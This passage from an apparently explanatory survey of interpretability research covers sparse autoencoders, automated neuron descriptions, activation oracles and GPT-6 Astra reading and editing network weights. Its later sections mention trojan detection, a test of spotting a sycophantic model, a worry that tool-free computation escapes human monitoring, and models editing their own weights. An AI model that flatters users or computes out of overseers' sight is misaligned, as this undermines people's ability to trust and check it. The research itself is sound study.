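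A larger dictionary reduces the error but tends to split general features into narrow ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and looked for a "say during" feature active on all of them. Each feature they found covered only some of the prompts, and features became more specific as the dictionary grew. A smaller dictionary would have broader features but would capture less of the computation. The team grouped features by hand instead, which is slow and probably loses information.

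Absorption is a related problem, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for US cities and another for New York. Both should be active when the text mentions New York, but the sparsity term penalizes two active features more than one. The autoencoder can reduce its loss by building the "US city" direction into the New York feature and leaving the general feature off. This lowers the penalty in the same way as in the table above, where one feature for code was penalized less than two for a city name and a date. The general feature now means "US cities except New York", so anyone who relies on it to detect mentions of US cities will miss those of New York.

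More training data does not reliably solve this. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens and found that those trained on less data often had less absorption. McDougall and colleagues used nested dictionaries, in which smaller groups of features must also reconstruct the activations on their own. They still list splitting as an open problem.

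Two training runs on the same model and data can also produce different dictionaries, and so different concepts. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an autoencoder identifiable if separate runs with unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same features, apart from their order and sign. Ordinary sparse autoencoders have no such guarantee.

Ghosh and colleagues compared the features autoencoders learned from smaller training sets with those learned from 500 million tokens. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, with one common design, only 2 per cent of the features had a close match after 5 million tokens and 29 per cent after 50 million. Yet the reconstructions after 50 million tokens were almost as good as those after 500 million. Two autoencoders can therefore be about equally accurate even though most of their features differ.

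Earlier studies, which Ghosh and colleagues summarise, suggest that the disagreement is not just noise. Paulo and Belrose found that changing only the random starting point produced substantially different features. Lan and colleagues found that the features from different runs nevertheless cover similar regions of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features carry little predictive information and fall into groups, each of which reappears as a whole from run to run. Similarly, any position on a map can be given in terms of north and east or in terms of two diagonals. This is reassuring for someone who only needs a good reconstruction, but less so for someone who wants to claim that a particular feature is a real unit of the subject model.

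### Errors that carry over into explanations

A sparse autoencoder has a simple design, but it is still a trained network with thousands or millions of neurons of its own. Like a transcoder, it is trained to match the subject model's activations. A transcoder can match them without computing them the way the subject model does, and any explanation based on its features will then misdescribe how the subject model computes them.

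Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case of this with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is "Denmark". When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph showed a chain of features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer, and the chain disappeared. This made the graph easier to read. Cross-layer transcoders generally gave shorter paths, averaging 2.3 steps on one test prompt compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. But if the subject model contains the chain, the shorter account is wrong about the mechanism.

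The team also made the same changes to the original model and to the corrected replacement, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the differences grew from layer to layer. Larger dictionaries gave more accurate reconstructions but did slightly worse on this test of faithfulness.

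Interventions on the original model provide a better check, although they are not fully independent of the transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues held the activations up to a chosen layer at values calculated from the transcoder's features, so some effects before that layer must agree with the graph even if it is wrong. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento. Even these changes can only test features in the dictionary, because a mechanism in the error terms has no feature for researchers to suppress.

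## Having a language model describe each part and score the description

A sparse autoencoder can find millions of features but doesn't label them. There are too many for people to label by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels and, usually, test them. Most of this work builds on the method OpenAI published in May 2023 for describing the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

### Describe, simulate, compare

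The method deals with one neuron at a time and uses GPT-4 as both the explainer and the simulator. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, go through the steps:

1. A program runs GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and keeps the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. GPT-4 receives examples of these texts with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description, such as "days of the week".
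3. A separate run of GPT-4 receives the description and some text, but not the activations. It predicts the activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, which is the explanation score.

If aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then:

score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

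A score of 1 means that the two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Suppose a neuron responds to the names of days and months, but GPT-4 has described it as "days of the week". On a ten-token text, the activations might look like this:

| Token | We | met | on | Monday | and | again | on | Friday | in | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
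| Real | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Simulated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows have an average of 2. The top of the fraction is 110, and the two sums under the square root are 110 and 160, so the score is 110/√(110 × 160), or about 0.83. The description misses "May" completely but still scores above 0.8, the level at which OpenAI considered a neuron well explained. The description "days and months", with a simulated activation of 10 on all three words, would score 0.92.

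A neuron may be inactive on nearly all text, so a small random sample might not activate it. OpenAI therefore also scored descriptions on a mixture of random texts and texts that activate the neuron strongly. This requires fewer texts but makes the test easier. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) repeated the scoring with only random texts, for both features and other directions, and found significantly lower scores.

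GPT-4 both wrote and tested the descriptions, so their wording might have helped the simulator while telling people very little. OpenAI checked for this by asking people to compare descriptions, and people preferred the ones with higher scores.

### Results on GPT-2 XL

OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored poorly, and *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average score of 0.151. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were not very interesting. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

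More capable explainers got higher scores, although Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow. Scores also rose when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its description. OpenAI hoped that the method would keep improving as language models did. But scores fell sharply as the subject model got larger. OpenAI thought this might be because later layers are harder to explain.

Later results cast some doubt on that explanation. In the 8-billion-weight model that Choi and colleagues studied, the average score fell until layer 11 and then rose. Another problem is that no short description can cover everything a polysemantic neuron responds to.

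OpenAI tried to get around this by searching for directions that are easier to describe than neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it and simulate its activations, adjusted the direction to fit the simulation better, and repeated these steps. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. But the search selected for directions that were easy to describe, so their scores aren't evidence that GPT-2 XL uses them.

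### Cheaper tests for millions of features

Simulation is expensive because the model has to predict a number for every token. For a sparse autoencoder's features, most of those numbers are zero. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argue that a good description should mainly help to distinguish text that activates a feature from text that doesn't. They proposed several tests of this:

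| Test | What it measures | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Can a model predict the activation on each token? | $3,600 | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Can a model tell whether the marked tokens are the active ones? | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Can a model tell whether a text activates the feature? | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
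| Embedding | Are activating texts closer in meaning to the description than other texts? | $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | Does the description make activating texts easier to predict? | – | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The costs are for 100 texts per feature. For the first three tests, they are based on 2024 prices for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. At those prices, testing 34 million features would cost about $230,000 with fuzzing and $1.2 million with simulation. Simulation at that price requires access to the model's token probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their best models. Without them, simulation costs about five times as much.

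Fuzzing agreed with human ratings better than simulation did, but the comparison covered only 81 descriptions. The tests sometimes give very different scores for the same feature, usually because they measure different things. The description "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing, where the marked tokens were either part of a link or obviously not. It scored only 0.19 on simulation, because it doesn't specify which part of a link activates the feature.

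Another description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It was good enough for recognising the right tokens once someone had marked them, but it didn't help in picking out the texts that activate the feature, because almost any text contains such a verb. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test for this reason.

The quality of a description also depends on which examples the explainer is given. Given only the strongest activations of one feature, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given examples of all strengths, it added "buff" and "Buffy", and detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the strongest examples alone worked better. They were clearly about food, and the description based on them scored 0.89, while a wider selection produced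 a vague description about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

All these tests have trouble with near misses. If a feature responds to a word only in certain contexts, randomly chosen texts will rarely include that word in a different context, so a description that ignores the context can score as well as one that includes it. Paulo and colleagues suggest using texts that activate similar features as harder examples, and cite earlier work in which many descriptions could not distinguish a feature from its close neighbours.

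### A small explainer trained for the job

Paulo and colleagues made the tests cheaper. Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, trained smaller models to write the explanations and run the simulations. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 458,752 neurons.

The team started by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 descriptions of each of 2,000 neurons. The simulator, a version of Llama with 8 billion weights trained to predict activations from descriptions, picked the best description of each neuron. The team then trained GPT-4o-mini on the chosen descriptions, had it write 25 new ones for every neuron, and again kept the best.

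Generating many descriptions helps because their quality varies. For one neuron, the descriptions included "specific terms related to technical information", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. The average score of the best description follows a power law in the number generated, with large gains at first and small ones later.

The database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. The team also trained an explainer with only 8 billion weights on some of these descriptions, and it slightly outperformed the improved GPT-4o-mini.

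To compare automated descriptions with human ones, one of the researchers described 100 neurons by hand, with access to the simulator's scores. The automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. The comparison favored the automated method, which tried 25 descriptions per neuron while the researcher tried about three. Still, GPT-4 had done worse than people a year earlier, even though it was describing a much smaller model.

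The scores also depend heavily on the simulator. When a larger Llama model without special training simulated the same neurons from the same descriptions, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34. The machine was still ahead, but its score had dropped by more than a third. Choi and colleagues warn that training a simulator may teach it to rely on patterns in the wording that people can't interpret. A score of 0.61 from one simulator is therefore not comparable with a score of 0.151 from another.

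### Description quality in 2026

Researchers now often report an AutoInterp score instead of a correlation. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines it as the share of test texts for which a model, given only the description, correctly predicts whether the feature is active. If the feature is active in half of the texts, guessing gives an AutoInterp score of 0.5 but a correlation of about 0.

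Sparse autoencoder features score well on this scale. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.90 for features of Google's Gemma-2-2B. Neurons in ordinary transformers are still hard to describe. In *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026), GPT-4o-mini described 100 neurons from each of several models and then classified 20 new texts for each neuron. The score was 0.565 for a small ordinary transformer, 0.667 for a wider one, and 0.866 for a transformer of the same width as the wider one that can use only a few of its neurons at a time.

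GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so current models would probably write somewhat better descriptions. The improvement may be small, because Paulo and colleagues gained little by replacing Llama 3.1 70B with the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and descriptions from both scored about as well as a person's. With models this capable, the explainer's ability was no longer the main limit on the score. The choice of parts to describe seems to matter more.

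A score of 0.90 means that a model can usually use the description to separate texts that activate the feature from texts that don't, not that the description captures 90 per cent of what the feature does. The texts that don't activate the feature are often unrelated to the description.

### High scores and wrong descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of OpenAI's neuron descriptions, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fitted each description. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for words that activated each neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fitted the description. A manual check found more than 95 per cent of the test sentences valid.

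Precision, the share of words fitting the description that activate the neuron, averaged 0.64. The neuron described as "days of the week", for instance, activated on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday. Recall, the share of activating words that fit the description, averaged 0.50. Among these 300 neurons, scores from OpenAI's method were almost uncorrelated with these results (−0.1).

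Huang and colleagues give a simple example of how this can happen. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong. The score came from ten texts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. The strong ones all contain "2000", so the mistake will probably go unnoticed unless a random one contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is about 0.5 per cent.

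The recall figure is perhaps a little unfair, because the test counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI claimed only to explain a neuron's strongest activations. The same rule makes high precision easier, since even a faint response to a word that fits the explanation counts as a success, but more than a third of those words still produced no activation.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons as their descriptions suggest. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If some neurons represent the year, then replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran tests like this for years, numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. In most tasks, neurons selected by their descriptions had about the same effect as randomly selected ones, though neurons related to numbers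 did better.

The descriptions missed groups of neurons that mattered. When the researchers selected neurons by how closely their activations followed the relevant words, instead of by their descriptions, those neurons had a much larger effect. The failure could also mean that single neurons are the wrong thing to describe, since the researchers found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer.

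Part of the problem is that the descriptions are vague. More than 30 per cent contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" covers pasta, cheese or neither. Huang and colleagues suggest that a more formal notation, such as a programming language, might be better for technical decisions.

### Similar scores for random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an explanation of what a model has learned should look different when the weights are random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this on Pythia, a family of open language models. They used versions with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and trained sparse autoencoders on each of the following:

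- the normal model
- the model as it was before any training
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size
- the same, but with the original lists of numbers for each token kept
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers each time a token appeared

Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the team scored the descriptions with fuzzing. Descriptions for the trained and random models scored similarly, while those for the control scored much worse. Standard measures of how well the autoencoders reconstruct activations showed broadly the same pattern.

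Random layers scramble the numbers for each token the same way every time, so an autoencoder can still find a feature for a particular word. Examples from random models include features that activate on "trainers", "papers" and "tasks". These features are easy to describe, and an accurate description earns a high score even though the model has learned nothing about the word.

In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter attributed the result to a problem with how researchers evaluate autoencoders, and offered to bet that features from random networks are much worse than those from real ones. Another pointed out that Anthropic had tried random weights on a one-layer model in 2023. Anthropic also found many single-word features, but could not make much sense of the others.

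Heap and colleagues largely agree. They measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. Features became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not of the random ones. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. Heap and colleagues say that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders succeed on trained models, but that their results don't show that autoencoders fail on them either.

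Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained subject model and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, the features' directions were random and fixed. In another, they could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. In a third, the encoder's weights stayed random. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, almost as high as the 0.90 for fully trained ones.

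The autoencoders could still learn something despite their random parts, because the rest of each one trained normally. Where the directions could move, training could account for up to 36 per cent of a direction's squared length, which may be enough to carry useful information. Even so, the experiment shows that a feature can have a good description when its direction is mostly random, so a high score is weak evidence that the direction is a real unit of the subject model.

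### What activates a part and what the part does

A description can be accurate about when a neuron activates but leave out what the neuron does, as with OpenAI's full-stop neuron. A neuron's activation depends on its input weights, while its effect depends on its output weights and on everything that comes after it. In the absolute-value network, if B's output weight were −1 instead of 1, the network would return x. If the weight were 0, B would have no effect. "Activates on negative numbers" is accurate in all three cases and would get the same score.

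OpenAI also had a score that takes the output into account. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's predictions change:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations / change with the neuron's average activation)

A perfect simulation scores 1, and one no better than always using the average scores 0. Calculating this score takes a lot of computation, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute. The ablation score gives more weight to errors that affect the output, but the description still covers only what activates the neuron. In the absolute-value network, a perfect simulation of B would score 1 whether B's output weight was 1 or −1.

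Paulo and colleagues described some features by their effects instead. One feature in the model Gemma 2 9B makes it produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate the feature have no simple description. Their intervention score strengthens a feature while the model writes, then gives the text to another model and measures how much more likely the description has become:

intervention score = average of [log p(description | altered text) − log p(description | normal text)]

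A very strong intervention could score highly just by making the model repeat the same few words, so the researchers compared interventions of equal strength. Features of the trained autoencoder scored higher than those of a randomly initialised one, and the real descriptions scored higher than randomly assigned ones.

Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. Some features that seem impossible to describe may therefore just need a description of their effects. A complete account would also have to explain how earlier parts of the model produce the activation and how later parts use it. Choi and colleagues say their descriptions don't explain this but could be a starting point for methods that do.

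## Models trained or asked to read activations and weights

A label for a neuron or feature describes only what makes it active. Researchers often want to know other things, such as which instructions a model is following or what it is about to do. Some train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer in ordinary sentences. Others give a language model the weights instead.

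### Questions about activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) named the first of these tasks in *LatentQA*. They train the explainer on questions whose answers they already know:

1. The researchers give the subject model an instruction, such as "answer like a pirate", followed by some text. They record the activations at one of its layers.
2. Another language model, which can see the instruction, writes questions and answers about it, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate".
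3. The explainer starts out as a copy of the subject model. It receives the question and some placeholder tokens, and a program replaces the activations at the placeholders with the recorded ones.
4. Training adjusts the explainer's weights until its answers match the known ones.

Starting from a copy helps because a direction in the activations then means roughly the same thing in both models. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists this method separately from Patchscopes, which insert activations into a language model that has had no extra training and rely on its existing abilities.

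Pan and colleagues tested the explainer on tasks with known answers, such as recovering a hidden instruction. The explainer did better than probes, small classifiers that each predict one property from activations.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained explainers on a wider mix of tasks. Besides answering questions about instructions, these activation oracles learned to answer yes-or-no questions about a text from its activations and to predict the words around the point where the activations came from. Predicting words needs no hand-made answers, so any text can serve as training data. The best activation oracles matched or beat earlier methods that use the model's internals on four tests, and were the best method of any kind on three. Interpretability agents can also use activation oracles as a tool.

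Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026) removed the need for known answers. Their natural language autoencoder resembles a sparse autoencoder with text in the middle instead of a list of features. One language model turns an activation into a description, a second turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards both models when the result is close to the original. An accurate reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation. Some sentences may still be false, because a false detail doesn't worsen the reconstruction if the second model ignores it.

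### Answers from the explainer's own knowledge

These explainers are language models that have learned many facts themselves, so they can produce a correct answer that isn't in the activations. Suppose the subject model is processing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and a researcher gives the explainer the activations for "Dallas" and asks which state they represent. The explainer might detect a representation of Texas, or it might detect only Dallas and use its own training to supply the state. It outputs "Texas" in both cases, but in the second case the output isn't evidence that the subject model has identified the state.

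Training the explainer to recover the surrounding words could make it more likely to reconstruct the prompt from the activations and then answer as any model would after reading that prompt.

A few comparisons help tell the cases apart. Asking the same question with activations from an unrelated prompt shows how much of the answer the explainer can guess from the question alone. Giving the prompt to an ordinary language model as text shows how much of the answer can be inferred without activations. In the Dallas example, a researcher could also suppress the subject model's "Texas" features, record the activations again and repeat the question. If the explainer still answers "Texas", it probably isn't relying on those features.

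Karvonen and colleagues partly addressed the problem by testing the explainer on models given extra training that taught them, for example, a secret word or facts about invented people. The explainer had never trained on these models, so it could not have memorised their secrets. It could still guess a secret word from hints in the conversation, so the comparison with an ordinary model that reads the conversation matters.

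### Networks that learn to read weights

Activations exist only for inputs that someone has run. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt combines several unusual things, and nobody tries that combination, the activations will not reveal the misbehaviour. The weights determine the behaviour whether or not anyone triggers it, and Atkinson sees this as a reason to study them directly, as well as activations.

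*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes early work that treated collections of trained networks as data. Researchers trained models on the networks' weights to predict how well a network would perform or to find similar networks. Atkinson describes a later, more ambitious project by Langosco and colleagues that detected trojans in image models. Trojans are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

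All such work has to cope with the many equivalent orderings of a layer's neurons. There are several ways to do this:

- A graph network treats the neurons as points joined by connections, with no order to begin with. Atkinson calls these designs elegant but slow and memory-intensive.
- A network can share its own weights in a pattern that makes the order irrelevant. This is more efficient, but usually needs a new design for each type of subject model.
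- Researchers can add reordered copies of each subject model to the training data, so that the reader learns to ignore the order.
- An algorithm can first rearrange one network's neurons to line up with another's, which Han and colleagues say also makes it possible to merge the two.

Atkinson tried the third approach, starting with an image-recognition network with 1.2 million weights. Atkinson reset the last 400,000 and retrained them to recognise one randomly chosen category out of 1,000, and did this 60,000 times. A transformer with 400 million weights then learned to name the category from the retrained weights. Without reordered copies, the right category was among its top ten guesses 47 per cent of the time. With up to 400 reordered copies of each network, this rose to 86.2 per cent, and its first guess was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would put the right category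 in the top ten 1 per cent of the time and get it right on the first guess 0.1 per cent of the time.

The reader did much worse when the subject networks recognised two categories instead of one. Its top ten guesses included both categories only 8.1 per cent of the time, though they included at least one 56 per cent of the time.

Atkinson also tested whether the reader's answers depended on what the networks do. Scrambling the order of a layer's neurons without moving the matching weights in the next layer ruins a network's behaviour but preserves simple statistics, such as the typical size of its weights. A reader that depended only on behaviour should then do no better than chance. Scrambling one layer lowered the reader's accuracy but left it far above chance, and scrambling more layers lowered it further. The reader apparently used both real structure and statistical shortcuts.

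It would be hard to apply this to a large language model. Atkinson's reader had a thousand weights for every weight it read, and at that ratio a reader for Kimi K3 would need 2.8 quadrillion weights. Nobody can train 60,000 frontier models to use as examples. The examples also need correct labels, which are hardest to get for the properties people most want to discover.

### GPT-6 Astra reads weights without tools

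A general-purpose language model might manage without such examples. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues tested this at MIT with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their paper, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2 November 2026), reports eight experiments. In some, Astra received the weights as text and had no tools. In others, it could write Python programs to analyse them, and in some of those it could also run the network.

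Honnibal, who wrote the language-processing library spaCy, objects in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (2026) that the summary moves from reading weights "just by looking" to repairing a language model as if both used the same technique. The table below is based on Honnibal's list of the conditions of each experiment.

| Task | Weights | Python | Could run the network | Result |
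|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | No | No | 4 of 4 right |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | No | No | 3 of 3 right |
| Repair a failing car controller | 172,000 | No | No | Success rose from 0 to 100% |
| Write game-playing networks | 20,000 | No | No | Beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
| Name a language model's language and copying heads | 7.2 million | Yes | No | 3 of 3 right |
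| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Yes | Up to 50 times | Beat small trained networks |
| Spot a sycophantic model | 270 million | Yes | No | Failed |
| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | Yes | Up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 right |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at maths | 800 million | Yes | Up to 50 times | 7.9 to 48.1% |
| Improve Gemma 3 at maths | 270 million | Yes | Up to 50 times | Little change |

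The first experiment used four small networks that had learned to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10 by 10 grid. Astra read all 17,253 weights of each network and named the right game every time, with 99 per cent confidence for Breakout.

This is less mysterious than it sounds. Each network has 500 inputs, one for each of five kinds of information about each of the 100 squares, and 32 neurons in its first layer. These connections account for 16,000 of the weights. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, calculated how strongly each input affects the first layer:

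strength of an input = √(sum of the squares of its 32 weights)

Three lines of Python turn these strengths into a map for each kind of information. In Breakout's map of the player's position, the strong weights form a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. The Pac-Man map shows the maze. Goedecke thinks most people could recognise at least three of the games from such maps. Astra had to do the calculation without running any code. Goedecke finds this neat, but calls it superhuman mental arithmetic rather than superhuman research.

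Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the prompt also labelled the inputs with roles such as agent, moving objects and obstacles. Four correct answers on labelled toy networks are weak evidence of a general ability. The three shapes are even weaker evidence, because the last layer's weights look almost like a picture of the shape. Astra named the shapes correctly but drew them as outlines, whereas the networks produce filled shapes.

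An open model running on a laptop can do this too. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) gave it the same prompts as Astra, also without tools. It named Pac-Man after 46 minutes, Breakout after 52 and Pong after 65, with 72 to 88 per cent confidence. It had not finished with Freeway when Willison published the results.

This may be partly because these models are good at turning long lists of numbers into pictures. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave Astra a file of colour values from a picture of a playing card, without its width or height or any hint of what it showed. Astra correctly guessed the jack of spades, though it was more confident that the picture showed a card than about which card it was. It gave the same answer when they changed the width to 94 pixels. The weights of a network that plays on a grid have a similar layout,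 but few of a language model's weights do, so success on the games may not carry over to language models. Eam and Skye also worry that a model able to do this much without tools could do a lot of computation that people can't monitor.

The car controller is the most convincing of the experiments without tools. The car had to reverse before jumping a ramp, and the trained network never managed this in 256 attempts. Astra received the weights and a recording of one failure, then changed 3.5 per cent of the weights in a single reply. With the edited weights, the car succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts. A lucky guess about the network's purpose would not have produced this result, but Maier notes that it is only one edit on one task.

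Astra also wrote networks from scratch. Its Breakout player scored 517.4 points, against 25.3 for a network trained for 500 million steps, but the trained networks did better at two other games. Maier argues that this isn't evidence of understanding trained weights. Astra worked out a simple strategy, moving the paddle to where the ball will land, and converted it into weights. The same strategy in ordinary code would have been a useful comparison.

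### The experiments with Python

The language-model experiments all used Python. In one, Takehi and colleagues removed the input and output layers from three small models that predict text one character at a time. Astra had to identify the language each model had learned and the attention heads in each that copy earlier text. According to Maier, Astra named the language correctly in all six attempts, but its stated confidence was only 0.48 to 0.62 with three options to choose from.

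Astra did better with the copying heads. In all three models, its lists matched the heads that measurements had identified, with no false positives. This is a good test of an explanation because the measurements give a definite right answer. Researchers had already published a way to find such heads from the weights, so Astra succeeded at automating a known analysis rather than at a new way of reading weights.

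In the test closest to a safety problem, Astra had to tell which version of Gemma 3 was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. Astra failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights to examine, even with Python. The researchers then let it see the attention patterns on texts of its choice, and it picked the right model in all three pairs, which random guessing would do one time in eight.

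The most publicised result was the edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and often gets stuck repeating the same lines. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93 per cent of its responses reached the 32,768-token limit. Astra linked the repetition to a direction in the activations and changed the output weights of two neuron blocks to counteract it. The edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model.

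| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, another maths test | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, a test of following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 responses that hit the limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that finding the edit took 158 turns of conversation, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting for a service to come back. Astra could also request up to 50 test runs, each with as many as hundreds of examples. The results varied oddly with the number of test runs allowed, and with 25 instead of 50, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1 per cent. Each allowance was tried only once, so nobody knows how much a second attempt would differ.

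Takehi and colleagues say that the edit removed an obstacle and didn't add mathematical ability. Gemma 3, which rarely loops, barely improved under the same procedure, from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent. The researchers also released the full logs of all their experiments, which allowed others to examine the edit closely.

### What the Qwen edit did

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, show that the edit is a form of steering. Call the output weights of a neuron block W, the neurons' activations a, and the looping direction u. The block normally adds Wa to the running list. An edit of this kind subtracts a multiple of u, and a second list of numbers, v, sets how large the multiple is:

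new output = Wa − (v · a)u

If Wa is (3, 1), u is (1, 0) and v · a is 2, the new output is (1, 1). The edit weakens the part of the output associated with looping and leaves the rest unchanged. Ordinary steering adds the same amount of a direction every time, whereas here the amount depends on the neurons' activations.

Astra found the direction by writing short texts with and without repetition and comparing the model's activations on them. Goedecke says a competent human researcher would have done the same. Wang and colleagues agree that the approach is standard, and add that the prompt had already mentioned looping as a possible problem. But they credit Astra with choosing short artificial texts, which gave a more effective direction than Qwen's real responses did.

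There aren't enough people to interpret large models by hand, so it isn't much of an objection to automated interpretability that a person could have done the same work. The time it takes is a more serious objection. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, estimates that Astra spent about eight hours choosing which weights to change and by how much. A standard optimisation method makes those choices in a couple of minutes and changes an eighth as many weights.

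Ordinary training is fast too. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, trained between 140 and 139,750 of Qwen's weights for two to nine minutes on the model's own correct answers. At the full token limit, the best of these edits scored about 46 per cent, while Astra's scored 52 per cent in the same tests. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, they scored 39.5 per cent and Astra's scored 6.7 per cent. A user may not need to change any weights. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent test in which the unedited model scored 44 to 52 per cent with its long reasoning mode switched off, which is the default setting.

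These alternatives also limit what we can conclude from the edit about the cause of the loops. Syed found that the trained changes were concentrated in the first three layers, where they had almost the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations. Astra's edit makes a different change, yet both reduce looping. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of the trained one raised the score to 62.2 per cent. Astra's success shows that its direction affects looping, but not that looping starts there or that Astra's account of the mechanism is complete.

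### A model that edits itself

Astra edited a much smaller model, but in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models access to their own weights. A model could write Python and request up to 20 test runs, but could not use gradients, the calculations ordinary training uses to adjust weights.

In one experiment, the researchers created a fault for the model to find. They copied the 27-billion-weight model and replaced eight rows of numbers in layer 30 with strong random noise, which left the copy unable to solve any problems. They then asked the undamaged model to repair the copy, telling it only that some values were corrupted.

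The model first attributed the damage to the earliest layers because the copy's activations grew larger with depth, but edits based on this idea failed. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median. The ratio was 1,397 in layer 30 and no more than about 162 in any other layer. After the model limited extreme values in that matrix and 19 others, the copy's accuracy on new problems rose from 0 to 33 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the undamaged model.

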